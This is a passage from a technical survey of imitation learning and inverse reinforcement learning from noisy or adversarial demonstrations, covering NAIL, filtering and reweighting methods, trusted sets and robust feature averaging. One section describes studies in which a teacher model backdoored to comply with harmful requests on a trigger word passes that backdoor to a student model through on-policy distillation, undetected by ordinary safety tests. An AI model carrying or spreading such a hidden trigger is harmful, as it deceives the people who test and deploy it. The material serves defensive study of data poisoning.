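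| NAILGUN, unknown smooth noise, deterministic expert | 150 rounds | 220 rounds |

With the constant from the proof, NAILGUN's figure at η = 0.2 is about 770 rounds. NAIL's guarantee is worse than the one for fixed recordings at η = 0.05, partly because it also covers experts whose behavior varies. At 100 questions per round, NAIL would require more than a billion answers, which no human expert could supply. A method can therefore avoid an exponential and still be impractical. Most of the benefit in this example depends on the expert being deterministic.

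### Two experiments with language models

Because a neural network has too many possible policies to run NAIL's weighting scheme, Sriraman and colleagues instead trained a student by gradient descent to match the teacher in contexts the student had written. Their versions of NAIL build these contexts from the student's most probable token at each step, whereas standard OPD samples tokens from the student's distribution. Each method has a forward version, which trains on tokens drawn from the teacher, and a reverse version, in which the teacher scores tokens proposed by the student.

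In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running sum after each. At η = 0.2, a random digit replaced the teacher's at a fifth of the steps, though it was sometimes correct by chance. After the first wrong digit, everything else the teacher wrote was random. Only about 0.3 percent of the recordings, roughly 9,000 of the 3 million used, were correct throughout. The original expert had needed about 160,000 clean examples to reach perfect accuracy.

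With clean data, plain cloning learned fastest, as the theory for clean experts suggests. With the noisy teacher, both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both OPD versions learned nothing useful. However, the setup favored NAIL, because the teacher's feedback also became random after the student made any mistake, even at η = 0, and a student that samples its tokens makes more mistakes. The forward version of OPD stayed near chance even with the clean teacher.

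In tests with shorter sums and lower error rates, noise sometimes helped plain cloning, possibly because it gave the student examples of what to do in unusual situations.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher was a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version. To add noise, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, from 1 to 4. The teacher's accuracy fell from 60 percent to zero, and its answers often degenerated into random characters.

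At temperature 1, all the online methods clearly beat cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40 percent. This differs from the first task, probably because the small student could not copy the larger teacher exactly. At temperature 4, cloning and both OPD versions ended at or near zero, while the NAIL versions rose above the student's initial 9 percent.

A student can thus learn something from a teacher that never solves a problem. The noise is relatively benign, though, because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the most likely token at each step stays the same. The result does not show that a student could learn from a teacher whose most likely tokens were wrong.

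Other experiments suggest that noise may not fully explain OPD's success. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared training on trajectories with and without noisy teacher signals and found similar improvement with both. The student's progress may therefore come partly from something other than matching the teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most accurate teacher was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether it gave higher probability to tokens in the student's correct answers than to tokens in the student's incorrect ones.

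### Experts may be worse at answering than at acting

The theory allows the kind of mistake to vary between states, but η limits the error rate in every state. An expert may be much less reliable in the unfamiliar situations that a poor learner creates. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who may be confident on an ordinary road but not in an emergency. Their interactive algorithm queries the expert only when the best action is uncertain, and its guarantee requires clear answers only in states that the clean expert would visit. On a simulated pole-balancing task, it performed as well as methods that query at every step, with far fewer queries.

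*Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes a teacher whose feedback becomes noisier in contexts it would rarely produce itself. Under some conditions, a student that practices in contexts more familiar to this teacher gets a guarantee at least as good as if it practiced in its own. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that a teacher that fails on a problem may still give useful advice on the steps the student took.

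The way experts are asked for labels can also cause errors. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) warns that people are likely to give worse steering labels when they are not fully in control, because the car seems to respond late. In its method, the human takes over when the car enters an unsafe state and hands back control afterward. This should make the labels more natural, but the human's mistakes again affect the states that follow, at least until the car regains control.

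### When the person answering is an attacker

NAILGUN can still work when an attacker answers some of the questions in the expert's place, as long as a coin flip that the attacker cannot influence decides which ones. The attacker may always give the same wrong answer, so ρ rises to 1 and the condition becomes α < 1/2. The proof uses only the limits on how often right and wrong answers occur, so it still applies. At α = 0.2, the number of rounds required rises from about 770 to about 2,800.

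Wrongly relying on smoothness is riskier. If the attacker gives the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions, that answer is more common than the right one and NAILGUN learns it, even though the condition appears to hold comfortably with ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.6.

An attacker who can choose which questions to answer needs far fewer corrupted answers, just as a few planted drives can outnumber the genuine ones in a rare situation. If the attacker gives every answer at one rare junction, no limit α below 1 on the share of corrupted answers holds there, and asking more questions only makes the learner more confident in the wrong action.

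Recent experiments with OPD test the extreme case, where the attacker supplies the teacher. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, trained a teacher to comply with harmful requests when a particular word appeared in the prompt. They then used that teacher to train a clean student on prompts, 2 percent of which contained the word. After OPD, the student complied with 89 percent of harmful requests containing the word, compared with 53 to 62 percent after three methods that trained on fixed answers from the same teacher. The backdoor also spread when Fu and colleagues removed the student's harmful responses from training, so the student did not need to produce the harmful behavior by chance before learning it.

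Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found the same weakness in training meant to make models safer. With the trigger in about 3 percent of prompts, the attack succeeded about 67 percent of the time on a 3-billion-parameter student and 50 percent on a 7-billion-parameter one. Both students became safer on harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have made the training look successful. Limiting the size of each update delayed the backdoor but did not reliably prevent it.

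These results fit the theory. Random errors average out because they are inconsistent, whereas a backdoored teacher gives the same wrong guidance every time the trigger appears, and the student cannot distinguish it from expert guidance. Asking again helps with poisoned recordings only if the teacher who answers is honest. Even then, a student that starts from those recordings may never reach the situation the attacker planted, and so never ask about it.

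Consulting several experts offers some protection. Sekhari and colleagues analyze learners that combine experts with different strengths. If the learner follows the majority, two competent experts can outvote one saboteur. Another rule counts only experts who strongly favor one action, which makes sense when the others are honest but unsure. But a saboteur who always gives the same answer appears completely confident, so in a difficult situation the saboteur's vote may be the only one counted.

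## Weighting and filtering suspect demonstrations

A learner that has only recordings, and no expert to ask, can try to work out which of them to believe. Most methods give each demonstration or record a weight w and minimize the weighted sum

Σ w_i · (log-loss on record i).

A weight of zero removes a demonstration, and equal weights give plain behavioral cloning. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights. Some favor demonstrations that agree with most of the others, and some compare every demonstration with a small trusted set. In robotics, engineers often base the weights on a rule of thumb about good motion or on the robot's measured success.

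A useful test case has seven drives through a junction, of which four are genuine and three were planted. The planted drives all turn right into a field. In the easy version, the genuine drives all go left. In the hard version, two go left and two go straight, because both roads lead to the destination. The most common action in the hard version is therefore the planted right turn, even though most of the drives are genuine.

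### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, look for the demonstrations that are most consistent with one another. They measure inconsistency by entropy, which is zero if a policy always takes the same action in a state and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. Their method solves

min over w of max over π of Σ w_d · U_d(π),

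where U_d(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices, averaged over the states in demonstration d. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to M, the minimum number of demonstrations that the learner assumes it can trust. The policy must also match the weighted demonstrations on a list of features, such as how often the car turns left at a junction. Many policies satisfy this, and the maximization picks the least committed of them. The minimization then picks the weights that leave even that policy with little uncertainty.

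In the easy version of the junction, with M = 4, the four genuine drives have an entropy of zero. Swapping one for a planted drive raises it to 0.56, so the method keeps the genuine ones. In the hard version, the four genuine drives have an entropy of 0.69, while three planted drives and one genuine drive have only 0.56. So the method keeps all the planted drives, even though they are a minority and M equals the number of genuine drives.

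Random errors are much easier to reject than systematic ones. In a small grid world, Hussein and colleagues combined two correct demonstrations with three random ones, and the method gave the random ones no weight. Random demonstrations conflict with each other, so they cannot form a consistent group even when they are the majority. When the bad demonstrations instead reversed the expert's actions, the method failed once they outnumbered the correct ones.

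In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues applied the method to a robot that makes tea. Three people gave 36 demonstrations, adding the ingredients in any order they liked, and the researchers added demonstrations that left out an ingredient. As they added more of these, the accuracy of plain behavior cloning fell, while that of the robust method held until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good. "Adversarial" here means structurally wrong, for example because the demonstrator was tired, and nobody designed the bad demonstrations to look consistent.

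The method also requires M to be known. If M were 5 in the junction example, the method would have to give some weight to at least one planted drive. The optimization problem is not convex, so the solver may miss the best weights, though Hussein and colleagues found that it performed well in practice.

### Weighting by an earlier copy's opinion

Noisy BC, which appeared earlier as a rival to the median-of-means method, does not need to know how many demonstrations are good. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train a policy by ordinary BC and then train a new one to maximize the average of

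π_old(a | s) · log π(a | s).

Each record's weight is the probability that the old policy gave its action. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the data into five parts and train one BC policy on each.
2. Average the action probabilities of the five policies.
3. Weight every record by the averaged probability of its action.
4. Train five new policies with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until there have been five rounds of training.

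For example, if a learner can fit any probabilities, plain BC reproduces each action's share of the data in a given state. The next round multiplies each share by itself and rescales, making the probabilities proportional to the squares of the shares. The round after that makes them proportional to the cubes, and so on, so common actions become more common.

| Round | Easy version: probability of left (genuine) | Hard version: probability of right (planted) |
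|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 81% | 79% |

Sasaki and Yamashina's method amplifies whichever action is most common. They assume that a noisy expert switches to a non-optimal policy with a small probability at each step, so the expert's own action is normally the most common. They acknowledge that their method can fit the bad behavior instead if that behavior is frequent or concentrated enough.

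With continuous actions, the most common action is the highest peak in the distribution, and a peak's height depends on how concentrated the actions are as well as how many there are. Suppose the genuine steering angles have a standard deviation of 1 degree and the planted ones, centered elsewhere, have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. If 30 percent of the records are planted, their peak is about twice as high as the genuine one. An attacker can produce such a peak just by repeating the same action.

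Sasaki and Yamashina tested their method on four simulated robots with several kinds of bad action. It did worst when the bad action was always zero and very well when bad actions were uniformly random. In one test, the demonstrations came from experts with error rates from 5 to 100 percent, and the learned policies still matched the clean expert on all three robots tried.

Part of the benefit comes from averaging several policies rather than from the weights. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the clean expert scores 1, a single BC policy had a mean score of 0.20 across the four robots, while five BC policies averaged together scored 0.44. The full method scored 0.75, but a version with only one policy scored 0.37.

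### A classifier that tolerates wrong labels

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021) builds on adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own behavior. Normally this training labels every demonstration as expert behavior, which mislabels the bad ones. The paper's method, RIL-Co, uses a loss function that makes the effects of these wrong labels partly cancel out.

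A loss is symmetric if the loss for labeling an example "expert" and the loss for labeling it "not expert" add up to the same constant whatever the classifier predicts. Log-loss is not symmetric, because its two values add up to about 1.4 when the classifier is undecided and about 3.0 when it is 95 percent sure.

Suppose a share q of the behavior in the demonstrations is the expert's and the rest is bad. The classifier compares the demonstrations with a pool in which the expert's share is r. Let L be the loss the classifier would have if it compared pure expert behavior with pure bad behavior, giving both sides equal weight. A mislabeled example contributes c minus its correct loss, so it cancels a correctly labeled one, and the loss on the mixed data works out to

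(q − r) · L + c(1 − q + r)/2.

The second term does not depend on the classifier, so as long as q is greater than r, the classifier that does best on the mixed data is also the best one for the clean comparison. For instance, with q = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the loss is 0.2L + 0.4c, and the signal is a fifth as strong as it would be with clean data.

The pool contains the policy's own behavior, so r rises as the policy improves. If the pool held only that behavior, and 80 percent of it matched the expert while only 70 percent of the demonstrations did, q − r would be negative and the classifier would learn to reject expert behavior. RIL-Co prevents this by filling half of the pool with bad behavior. Even a perfect policy then brings r only to 0.5, so q − r stays positive whenever more than half of the demonstrated behavior is good. The policy is trained to raise the classifier's loss, which it can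 do only by raising r, that is, by acting more like the expert.

This argument holds for every kind of bad behavior, including an attacker's, but it assumes that the learner has samples of that behavior to put in the pool. In practice, the learner has to guess which demonstrations are bad. RIL-Co trains two classifiers on different halves of the demonstrations, and each selects likely non-expert examples to train the other. This makes a classifier less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. But planted demonstrations that both classify as expert never enter the pool, so both continue to treat them as expert. In the hard version of the junction, three identical right turns could easily look more typical than two left turns or two straight ones.

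On simulated control tasks, RIL-Co was more robust than competing methods when up to 40 percent of the demonstrations came from weaker policies. Those demonstrations were clumsy but not designed to fool the classifiers. The method also requires practice, about 20 million steps in these experiments, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real car.

### Comparing everything with a trusted set

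None of these methods can reliably reject a consistent group of bad demonstrations, because the recordings alone do not show which group is genuine. A small collection of demonstrations known to be clean, called a trusted set, provides that information. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri use a trusted set to calculate a weight for each trajectory in a much larger, suspect collection.

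They train a discriminator on equal numbers of trajectories from the trusted set and the collection. Its output, d, is the estimated probability that a trajectory came from the trusted set. Suppose that left turns make up 8 percent of the trusted set but only 4 percent of the collection. The discriminator sees twice as many left turns from the trusted set, so the best value of d for a left turn is 2/3. In general, if P is the clean distribution and D the distribution of the collection, the best discriminator gives

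d = P / (P + D), and therefore d / (1 − d) = P / D.

For the left turn this ratio is 2, so weighting by it makes left turns count as if they were 8 percent of the collection. A kind of drive that never occurs in the clean distribution gets a ratio of 0. With exact ratios, the weighted loss on a large enough collection equals the loss on clean data, whatever the contamination. The policy trains only on the collection, and the trusted set is used only to calculate the weights.

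If a fraction ε of the collection is bad, the clean trajectories still appear at a rate of at least 1 − ε times their normal one, so no exact ratio can exceed 1/(1 − ε). Pandian and Baheri cap the weights at C = 2, which is enough for contamination of up to one half. They also set a minimum weight of 0.001. They prove that the learned policy's log-loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most

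2B · [(1 + C)² · Δ + clipping error],

plus terms that shrink with more data and an allowance for imperfect training. B is the largest possible loss on a trajectory, and Δ is the discriminator's average error. The clipping error is the average amount by which the limits change the exact weights. When the cap is at least 1/(1 − ε) and the minimum weight is low enough, the clipping error is zero, and Pandian and Baheri describe the bound as independent of the contamination rate.

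That independence is only apparent, because the cap has to rise with contamination. The excess loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 1/(2(1 + C)²).

| Contamination | Cap needed | Discriminator error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.056 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.001 |

The hard part is therefore training an accurate discriminator. At 95 percent contamination, its probabilities must be right to within about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The bound does not give the size of the trusted set needed to reach this accuracy. With only a few trusted trajectories, a large neural network could memorize them and assign d near zero to everything else.

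Pandian and Baheri tested contamination from 20 to 100 percent on four simulated robots, with the cap fixed at 2. Across the different kinds of corruption, their method retained more than 80 percent of its clean performance up to 60 percent contamination, while plain BC retained about half. At 80 percent contamination, the cap is too low for the theoretical bound to be informative. If the discriminator classified every trajectory correctly, the cap would reduce the weight of genuine trajectories from 5 to 2, giving a clipping error of 0.6. Training might not suffer, though, because all the genuine trajectories would lose the same proportion of their weight.

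The results at 100 percent corruption are harder to explain, and the theorem does not account for them. The collection then contains no clean trajectories to favor, and the exact weights are zero for anything the clean expert would never produce. If the discriminator rejected everything, all the weights would be at their minimum and the method would be equivalent to plain BC. Yet with every trajectory's actions corrupted, the method scored more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, while plain BC scored about 2,500. The discriminator may have favored the less damaged trajectories, or it may have favored more skilled behavior, since the collection came from a benchmark of medium-quality behavior and the trusted set came from experts.

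The corruptions were also simple. Pandian and Baheri added random noise to actions or states, shuffled parts of trajectories, or reversed the sign of rewards. An attacker who knew about the discriminator would instead make planted trajectories resemble the trusted ones everywhere except at the point of attack.

Trusted data only helps in situations it covers. If a particular junction occurs in 1 percent of drives, a trusted set of 50 drives has a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it. The discriminator then has no trusted evidence of which way the expert turns there. It may accept the planted drives along with the genuine ones, or reject both because the junction is missing from the trusted set, which would discard genuine but rare behavior.

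### Why a few trusted examples can outweigh a bad majority

When half or more of the data is contaminated, a learner cannot identify a single answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two alternatives. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives a few verified data points and must return one answer.

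Suppose 20 percent of 1,000 recorded steering angles are genuine and the rest may be anything. An adversary needs a cluster about as large as the genuine one, or about 200 records, to make a false average look plausible. The 800 bad records are enough for four such clusters, so there are about five candidates, including the genuine one. Bad records that form no cluster are easy to discard, and those close to the genuine ones can shift the average only slightly. A few verified recordings then show which cluster is genuine. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points, so a list of a thousand requires a handful, ignoring constants. Pan and colleagues relied on the same principle when they asked an expert about a single example.

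The early methods gave only rough answers. For an average, the error that Charikar and colleagues guarantee is of order σ/√g, ignoring logarithms, where σ bounds the spread of the genuine data and g is the genuine share. At 20 percent this is about 2.2σ. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain a much better answer when the genuine data follows a standard bell curve in d dimensions. To bring the error down to t standard deviations, the list needs about

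exp(log²(1/g)/t²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can manage with substantially fewer. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula.

Suppose g is 25 percent, t is one half and the dimension d is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the list has about 2,200 entries, and about 31 verified points are enough to choose from it. Estimating the average from verified points alone would take about 40,000 of them. However, the amount of untrusted data required grows as d to a power proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. In this example, that is far more data than anyone could collect, so the result shows what a trusted set could achieve in principle but is not a practical procedure.

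For imitation, the list of candidates can also be far longer. Suppose each demonstration covers one of 20 junctions, and at every junction half the demonstrations go left and half go right. Each of the 2^20 combinations of turns, about a million, is then consistent with half of the data being genuine. Estimating an average does not produce such a long list, because the adversary needs a whole cluster of data to support a single false value. Choosing among the million policies requires trusted evidence about every junction, since a policy's behavior at one junction may reveal nothing about its behavior at another. Trusted demonstrations can therefore replace a great deal of untrusted data only when a candidate policy's behavior in one situation indicates how it behaves in the others.

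### Selecting demonstrations for robots

Robotics researchers have recently produced many methods for selecting demonstrations, mostly to deal with demonstrators' uneven skill. Several rely on the smoothness of the motion. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) splits each movement into slow and fast components and uses their strength to identify the inefficient control typical of inexperienced operators. *Learning from the Best* (2026) combines a smoothness measure from rehabilitation medicine with a measure of the path's shape. Using the smoothness measure to select 50 of 300 demonstrations raised the success rate on a simulated transport task by 16 percent.

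A smoothness score doesn't measure whether the robot is doing the right thing. Picking up the wrong object smoothly would score well, and carefully correcting a slip might score badly. *CUPID* (2025) warns that intuitive measures of quality can select worse training data than random choice.

*CUPID* instead estimates each demonstration's effect on the robot's success. After training a policy on all the demonstrations, the researchers let the robot attempt the task and record how well it does. They then calculate an influence score for each demonstration, without retraining the policy each time. The score approximates how performance would change if that demonstration counted slightly more in training. Demonstrations with low scores are candidates for removal.

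*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence scores to choose demonstrations, and normalizes the gradients because earlier work found that this stabilizes the estimates. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the idea to large models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Like *CUPID*, it scores demonstrations by performance on the whole task rather than by error at individual steps, which may not reflect how mistakes accumulate.

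Measured success is a form of trusted information that can expose bad demonstrations even when they are consistent or in the majority. But it covers only the situations in which the robot is tested, so a planted demonstration that is useful in all of those and harmful in another would score well. Backdoors work this way, which is one reason they can evade filters.

Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* that discarding poor demonstrations is wasteful. They work with diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The early, high-noise stages determine the overall plan, and the late stages determine the fine details. A clumsy operator's recordings may show the right plan carried out with shaky hands, so the method uses them to train only the early stages. Recordings of a different task may still show how to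 grip an object, so the method uses them to train only the late stages. A smaller set of high-quality demonstrations is used to train every stage.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on noisy movements, simulated data that differed from reality, recordings of the wrong task and a large mixture of robot datasets. On two real tasks with the mixture, it did up to 33 percent better than the usual practice of training on all the data with a different weight for each dataset. It also kept improving as low-quality data was added, whereas the usual practice reached a plateau.

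These tests used poor or mismatched data, none of it designed to defeat the method. An attacker who knew which stages a recording would be used to train could corrupt those stages, for example by recording a shaky movement toward the wrong place. There appears to be no published test of any of these robot methods against an attacker who knows the selection rule, and the experiments on RM-ENT, Noisy BC, RIL-Co and density-ratio weighting did not include such an attacker either.

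## Inferring rewards when some demonstrations are bad

A single planted trajectory can ruin behavioral cloning, because the log-loss has no upper limit. The standard form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses only the average of the demonstrations' features. A few bad trajectories can usually shift that average by only a limited amount, so the resulting policy may lose little reward. The inferred reward function can have a much larger error, which matters because engineers often choose IRL to reuse that function in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

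### Matching an average

Maximum entropy IRL describes each trajectory ξ by a list of numbers φ(ξ), called its features, such as how many steps it took or how often the car braked hard. It assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(ξ), and that demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(w · φ) over every possible trajectory. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this is the most random distribution that has the same average features as the demonstrations. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. It repeatedly adjusts w in the direction of the gradient, which is

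(average features of the demonstrations) − (average features under the model).

If the demonstrators brake hard an average of 0.2 times per drive and the model predicts 0.5, the learner lowers the weight on hard braking until the two averages match. Two data sets with the same average features therefore produce the same reward function, even if the individual drives are very different.

Inverse reinforcement learning works well with clean data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the fitted distribution of trajectories approaches the best available one at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that every trajectory comes independently from the expert, so the result does not cover planted trajectories.

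Now suppose that a fraction ε of the trajectories is bad. If μ_E is the expert's average feature list and μ_A is the average of the bad trajectories, the learner's target becomes

(1 − ε)μ_E + εμ_A = μ_E + ε(μ_A − μ_E).

The target moves by ε times the distance between the bad trajectories and the expert's. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, it moves in the same proportion. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, uses this to show that a policy matching the contaminated target earns

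(1 − ε)V_E + εV_A,

where V_E and V_A are the expected rewards of the expert and of the bad trajectories. The regret is ε(V_E − V_A), which cannot exceed εR if every trajectory earns between 0 and R. At 1 percent contamination that is 0.01R, only about twice the 0.005R that no learner can avoid. Plain feature matching thus achieves, without any robust statistics, a guarantee that plain BC lacks.

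The guarantee holds only if the features capture everything the true reward depends on and some policy can produce the contaminated average. A forged recording, such as one with 10,000 hard stops in one minute, could shift the average arbitrarily far.

### A small grid with a cliff

A toy problem shows how the policy and the reward function can fail to match. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling off the cliff loses 10, and every step loses 1. The expert takes a safe route of six steps. The planted trajectories, which make up 10 percent of the data, fall off the cliff on the second step.

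| | Goals reached | Falls | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Planted | 0 | 1 | 2 | −12 |
| Average of the mixed data | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

A policy that matches the mixed average falls off the cliff one time in ten. Its regret is 1.6, 10 percent of the 16-point gap between the two trajectories.

Suppose these are the only two trajectories possible. If the true reward gap is 16 points, the Boltzmann model predicts one fall in about nine million attempts. In the data, one attempt in ten is a fall, so the learner infers a gap of log 9, or 2.2 points. Even one planted trajectory in a thousand would reduce the inferred gap to 6.9 points.

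In this grid, the wrong reward function does no harm to a planner that picks the highest-scoring trajectory, because the safe route still scores 2.2 points more than the fall. But suppose the learner is given the true step penalty of 1 point. Since the safe route takes four more steps than the fall, the learner estimates that reaching the goal is worth 6.2 points more than falling, when the true difference is 20. If engineers then use this reward function in a grid where the safe route takes ten steps, eight more than the fall, the extra 8-point penalty outweighs the 6.2 points and the planner walks off the cliff.

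### Averaging many features robustly

The demonstrations affect the result only through their average, so one fix is to replace that average with a robust estimate. The median or the median-of-means would work for a single feature, but a reward function may have hundreds of features, and planted trajectories can be very hard to detect when there are that many.

Suppose there are 400 features, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 across the genuine trajectories. A typical genuine trajectory is then about √400 = 20 from the mean. An attacker plants 1 percent of the data and makes each planted trajectory 1 above the mean in every feature. Each planted trajectory is also 20 from the mean, and no single feature looks odd. But the planted trajectories all lie in the same direction from the mean, so they shift the average by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

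Taking the median of each feature separately does not help here. Each median moves by only about 0.013, but the 400 small errors combine to a distance of 0.25, slightly more than the error of the plain average. However, more extreme planted values would not move the medians any further. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this coordinate-wise median can have error of order ε√d in d dimensions, even with unlimited data. The same is true of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

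Filtering methods instead exploit the fact that the planted trajectories lie in one direction. Along that direction the genuine trajectories have a variance of 1, while the planted ones add about 0.01 × 20² = 4. A filter works roughly as follows:

1. Compute the average of the remaining trajectories and their variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data would produce, return the average.
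4. Otherwise, remove some of the trajectories that lie farthest out in that direction, and repeat.

Planted trajectories at distance L shift the average by εL and add about εL² to the variance, so a shift of size s adds about s²/ε to the variance. Once the filter has reduced the variance in every direction to order σ², the level for clean data, the remaining shift is at most of order σ√ε. This bound does not depend on the number of features, so the error is of the same order as the best possible error for a single feature under the same assumption.

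| Number of features | Coordinate-wise median, ε√d | Filtering, √ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The table assumes 1 percent contamination and σ = 1, and it ignores constants. The comparison favors the median because the median's figures assume normally distributed data, while those for filtering require only the variance limit. For normally distributed data, the best possible error is even lower.

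*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that filtering scales to hundreds of dimensions, with an error barely distinguishable from ordinary sampling noise.

Another problem for the median is that feature counts in driving rarely follow a bell curve. If the expert divides its drives equally among three roads, the median number of visits to each road is zero, even though every drive must use one of them. A filter avoids this mistake because it returns an average of real trajectories, but it may discard a rare maneuver that the expert performs on purpose.

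Filtering is also not always worthwhile. Plain averaging has an error of ε times the planted trajectories' distance from the expert's. This exceeds the filter's worst-case error of σ√ε only if that distance is more than σ/√ε, which is ten standard deviations at 1 percent contamination. A filter can do better than its worst case, but its guarantee improves on plain averaging only when the planted trajectories are very different from the expert's or the expert is very consistent.

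### Why a robust average is not yet a guarantee

There appears to be no published theorem bounding the error of the reward that maximum entropy IRL infers from a robust average. If the goal is only to imitate the expert in the same environment, existing results combine easily to bound the regret. Let e be the error of the filtered average, and suppose the learner chooses the policy whose average features are closest to it. The expert's average features are within e of the filtered average, so the chosen policy's are too, and the two differ by at most 2e. The regret is then at most 2e times the length of the true weight vector. The learner needs to know how the environment responds to its actions, but IRL generally requires that anyway.

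Recovering the weights is harder. The Boltzmann model belongs to a class of distributions called exponential families, and two results for that class come close to what is needed. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) proves that, under contamination, the weights of such a model can be estimated with an error that grows with √ε and only very slowly with the number of weights. *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, an error of size e in the average features leads to an error of order e in the weights.

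Those conditions are the obstacle, because a small error in the averages causes a small error in the weights only if the averages change noticeably when the weights do. In the cliff grid, they barely change. At a gap of 16 points the model predicts a fall in one of nine million attempts, and at a gap of 9.2 points in one of 10,000. The average number of falls therefore differs by only 0.0001, far less than any robust estimator could detect at realistic levels of contamination. In general, demonstrations give less information about how bad a disaster would be when the expert avoids it more reliably.

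Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that feature matching and maximum likelihood give different answers on a finite data set when the environment is random, so theorems about exponential families do not carry over directly. The spread σ can also grow with the horizon, because demonstrations in which the expert takes different roads at the start will differ at every later step.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) gives a complete guarantee for a related problem, in which a learner recommends an action in each round and then sees what the expert chose. A round is corrupted if the expert's choice is worse, by the expert's own criterion, than the recommendation. The learner's total regret is of order d + C for any number of rounds, where d is the number of weights and C is the total corruption. If a fraction ε of the rounds is corrupted by a bounded amount each, the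 regret per round settles at order ε. The guarantee applies to the quality of the recommendations and does not ensure that the learner finds the right weights. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee for rewards that a learner infers from corrupted comparisons between trajectories.

### A reliability score for every action

Instead of correcting the average, a learner can estimate how far to trust each demonstrated action. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, build this into the model of the demonstrator. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is proportional to

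exp(α · Q(s, a)),

where α is the action's reliability, between 0 and 1. It plays the role of β in the Boltzmann model, except that each action has its own value. An action with α = 0 is random and reveals nothing about the reward.

The learner has to infer the reliabilities along with the reward. It first estimates how reliable each action is under its current reward function. It then updates the reward function, giving more weight to the actions that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

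A learner that could freely call any action unreliable could dismiss all its data, so the model needs a prior on how reliable actions are likely to be. Zheng and colleagues write an action's reliability as α = exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak means that most actions should be fully reliable, and the tails mean that a few may be very unreliable, a pattern they call sparse noise.

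When two actions differ in value by 4 and the record shows the worse one, the best-fitting reliability is about 0.1 with the settings that Zheng and colleagues used. It is about 0.3 if a bell curve with the same height at zero replaces the Laplace prior, because a bell curve makes large values of γ much less plausible. The Laplace version therefore comes closer to ignoring a large mistake.

In simulated grids, Zheng and colleagues generated 10 percent of the trajectories with reliabilities averaging 0.1 and the rest with reliabilities averaging 0.9. To make bad trajectories easier to detect, they gave all the actions in a trajectory the same reliability. Their method recovered the reward more accurately than either the bell-curve version or ordinary Bayesian IRL, which treats every action as equally reliable. It was also better at identifying the bad trajectories.

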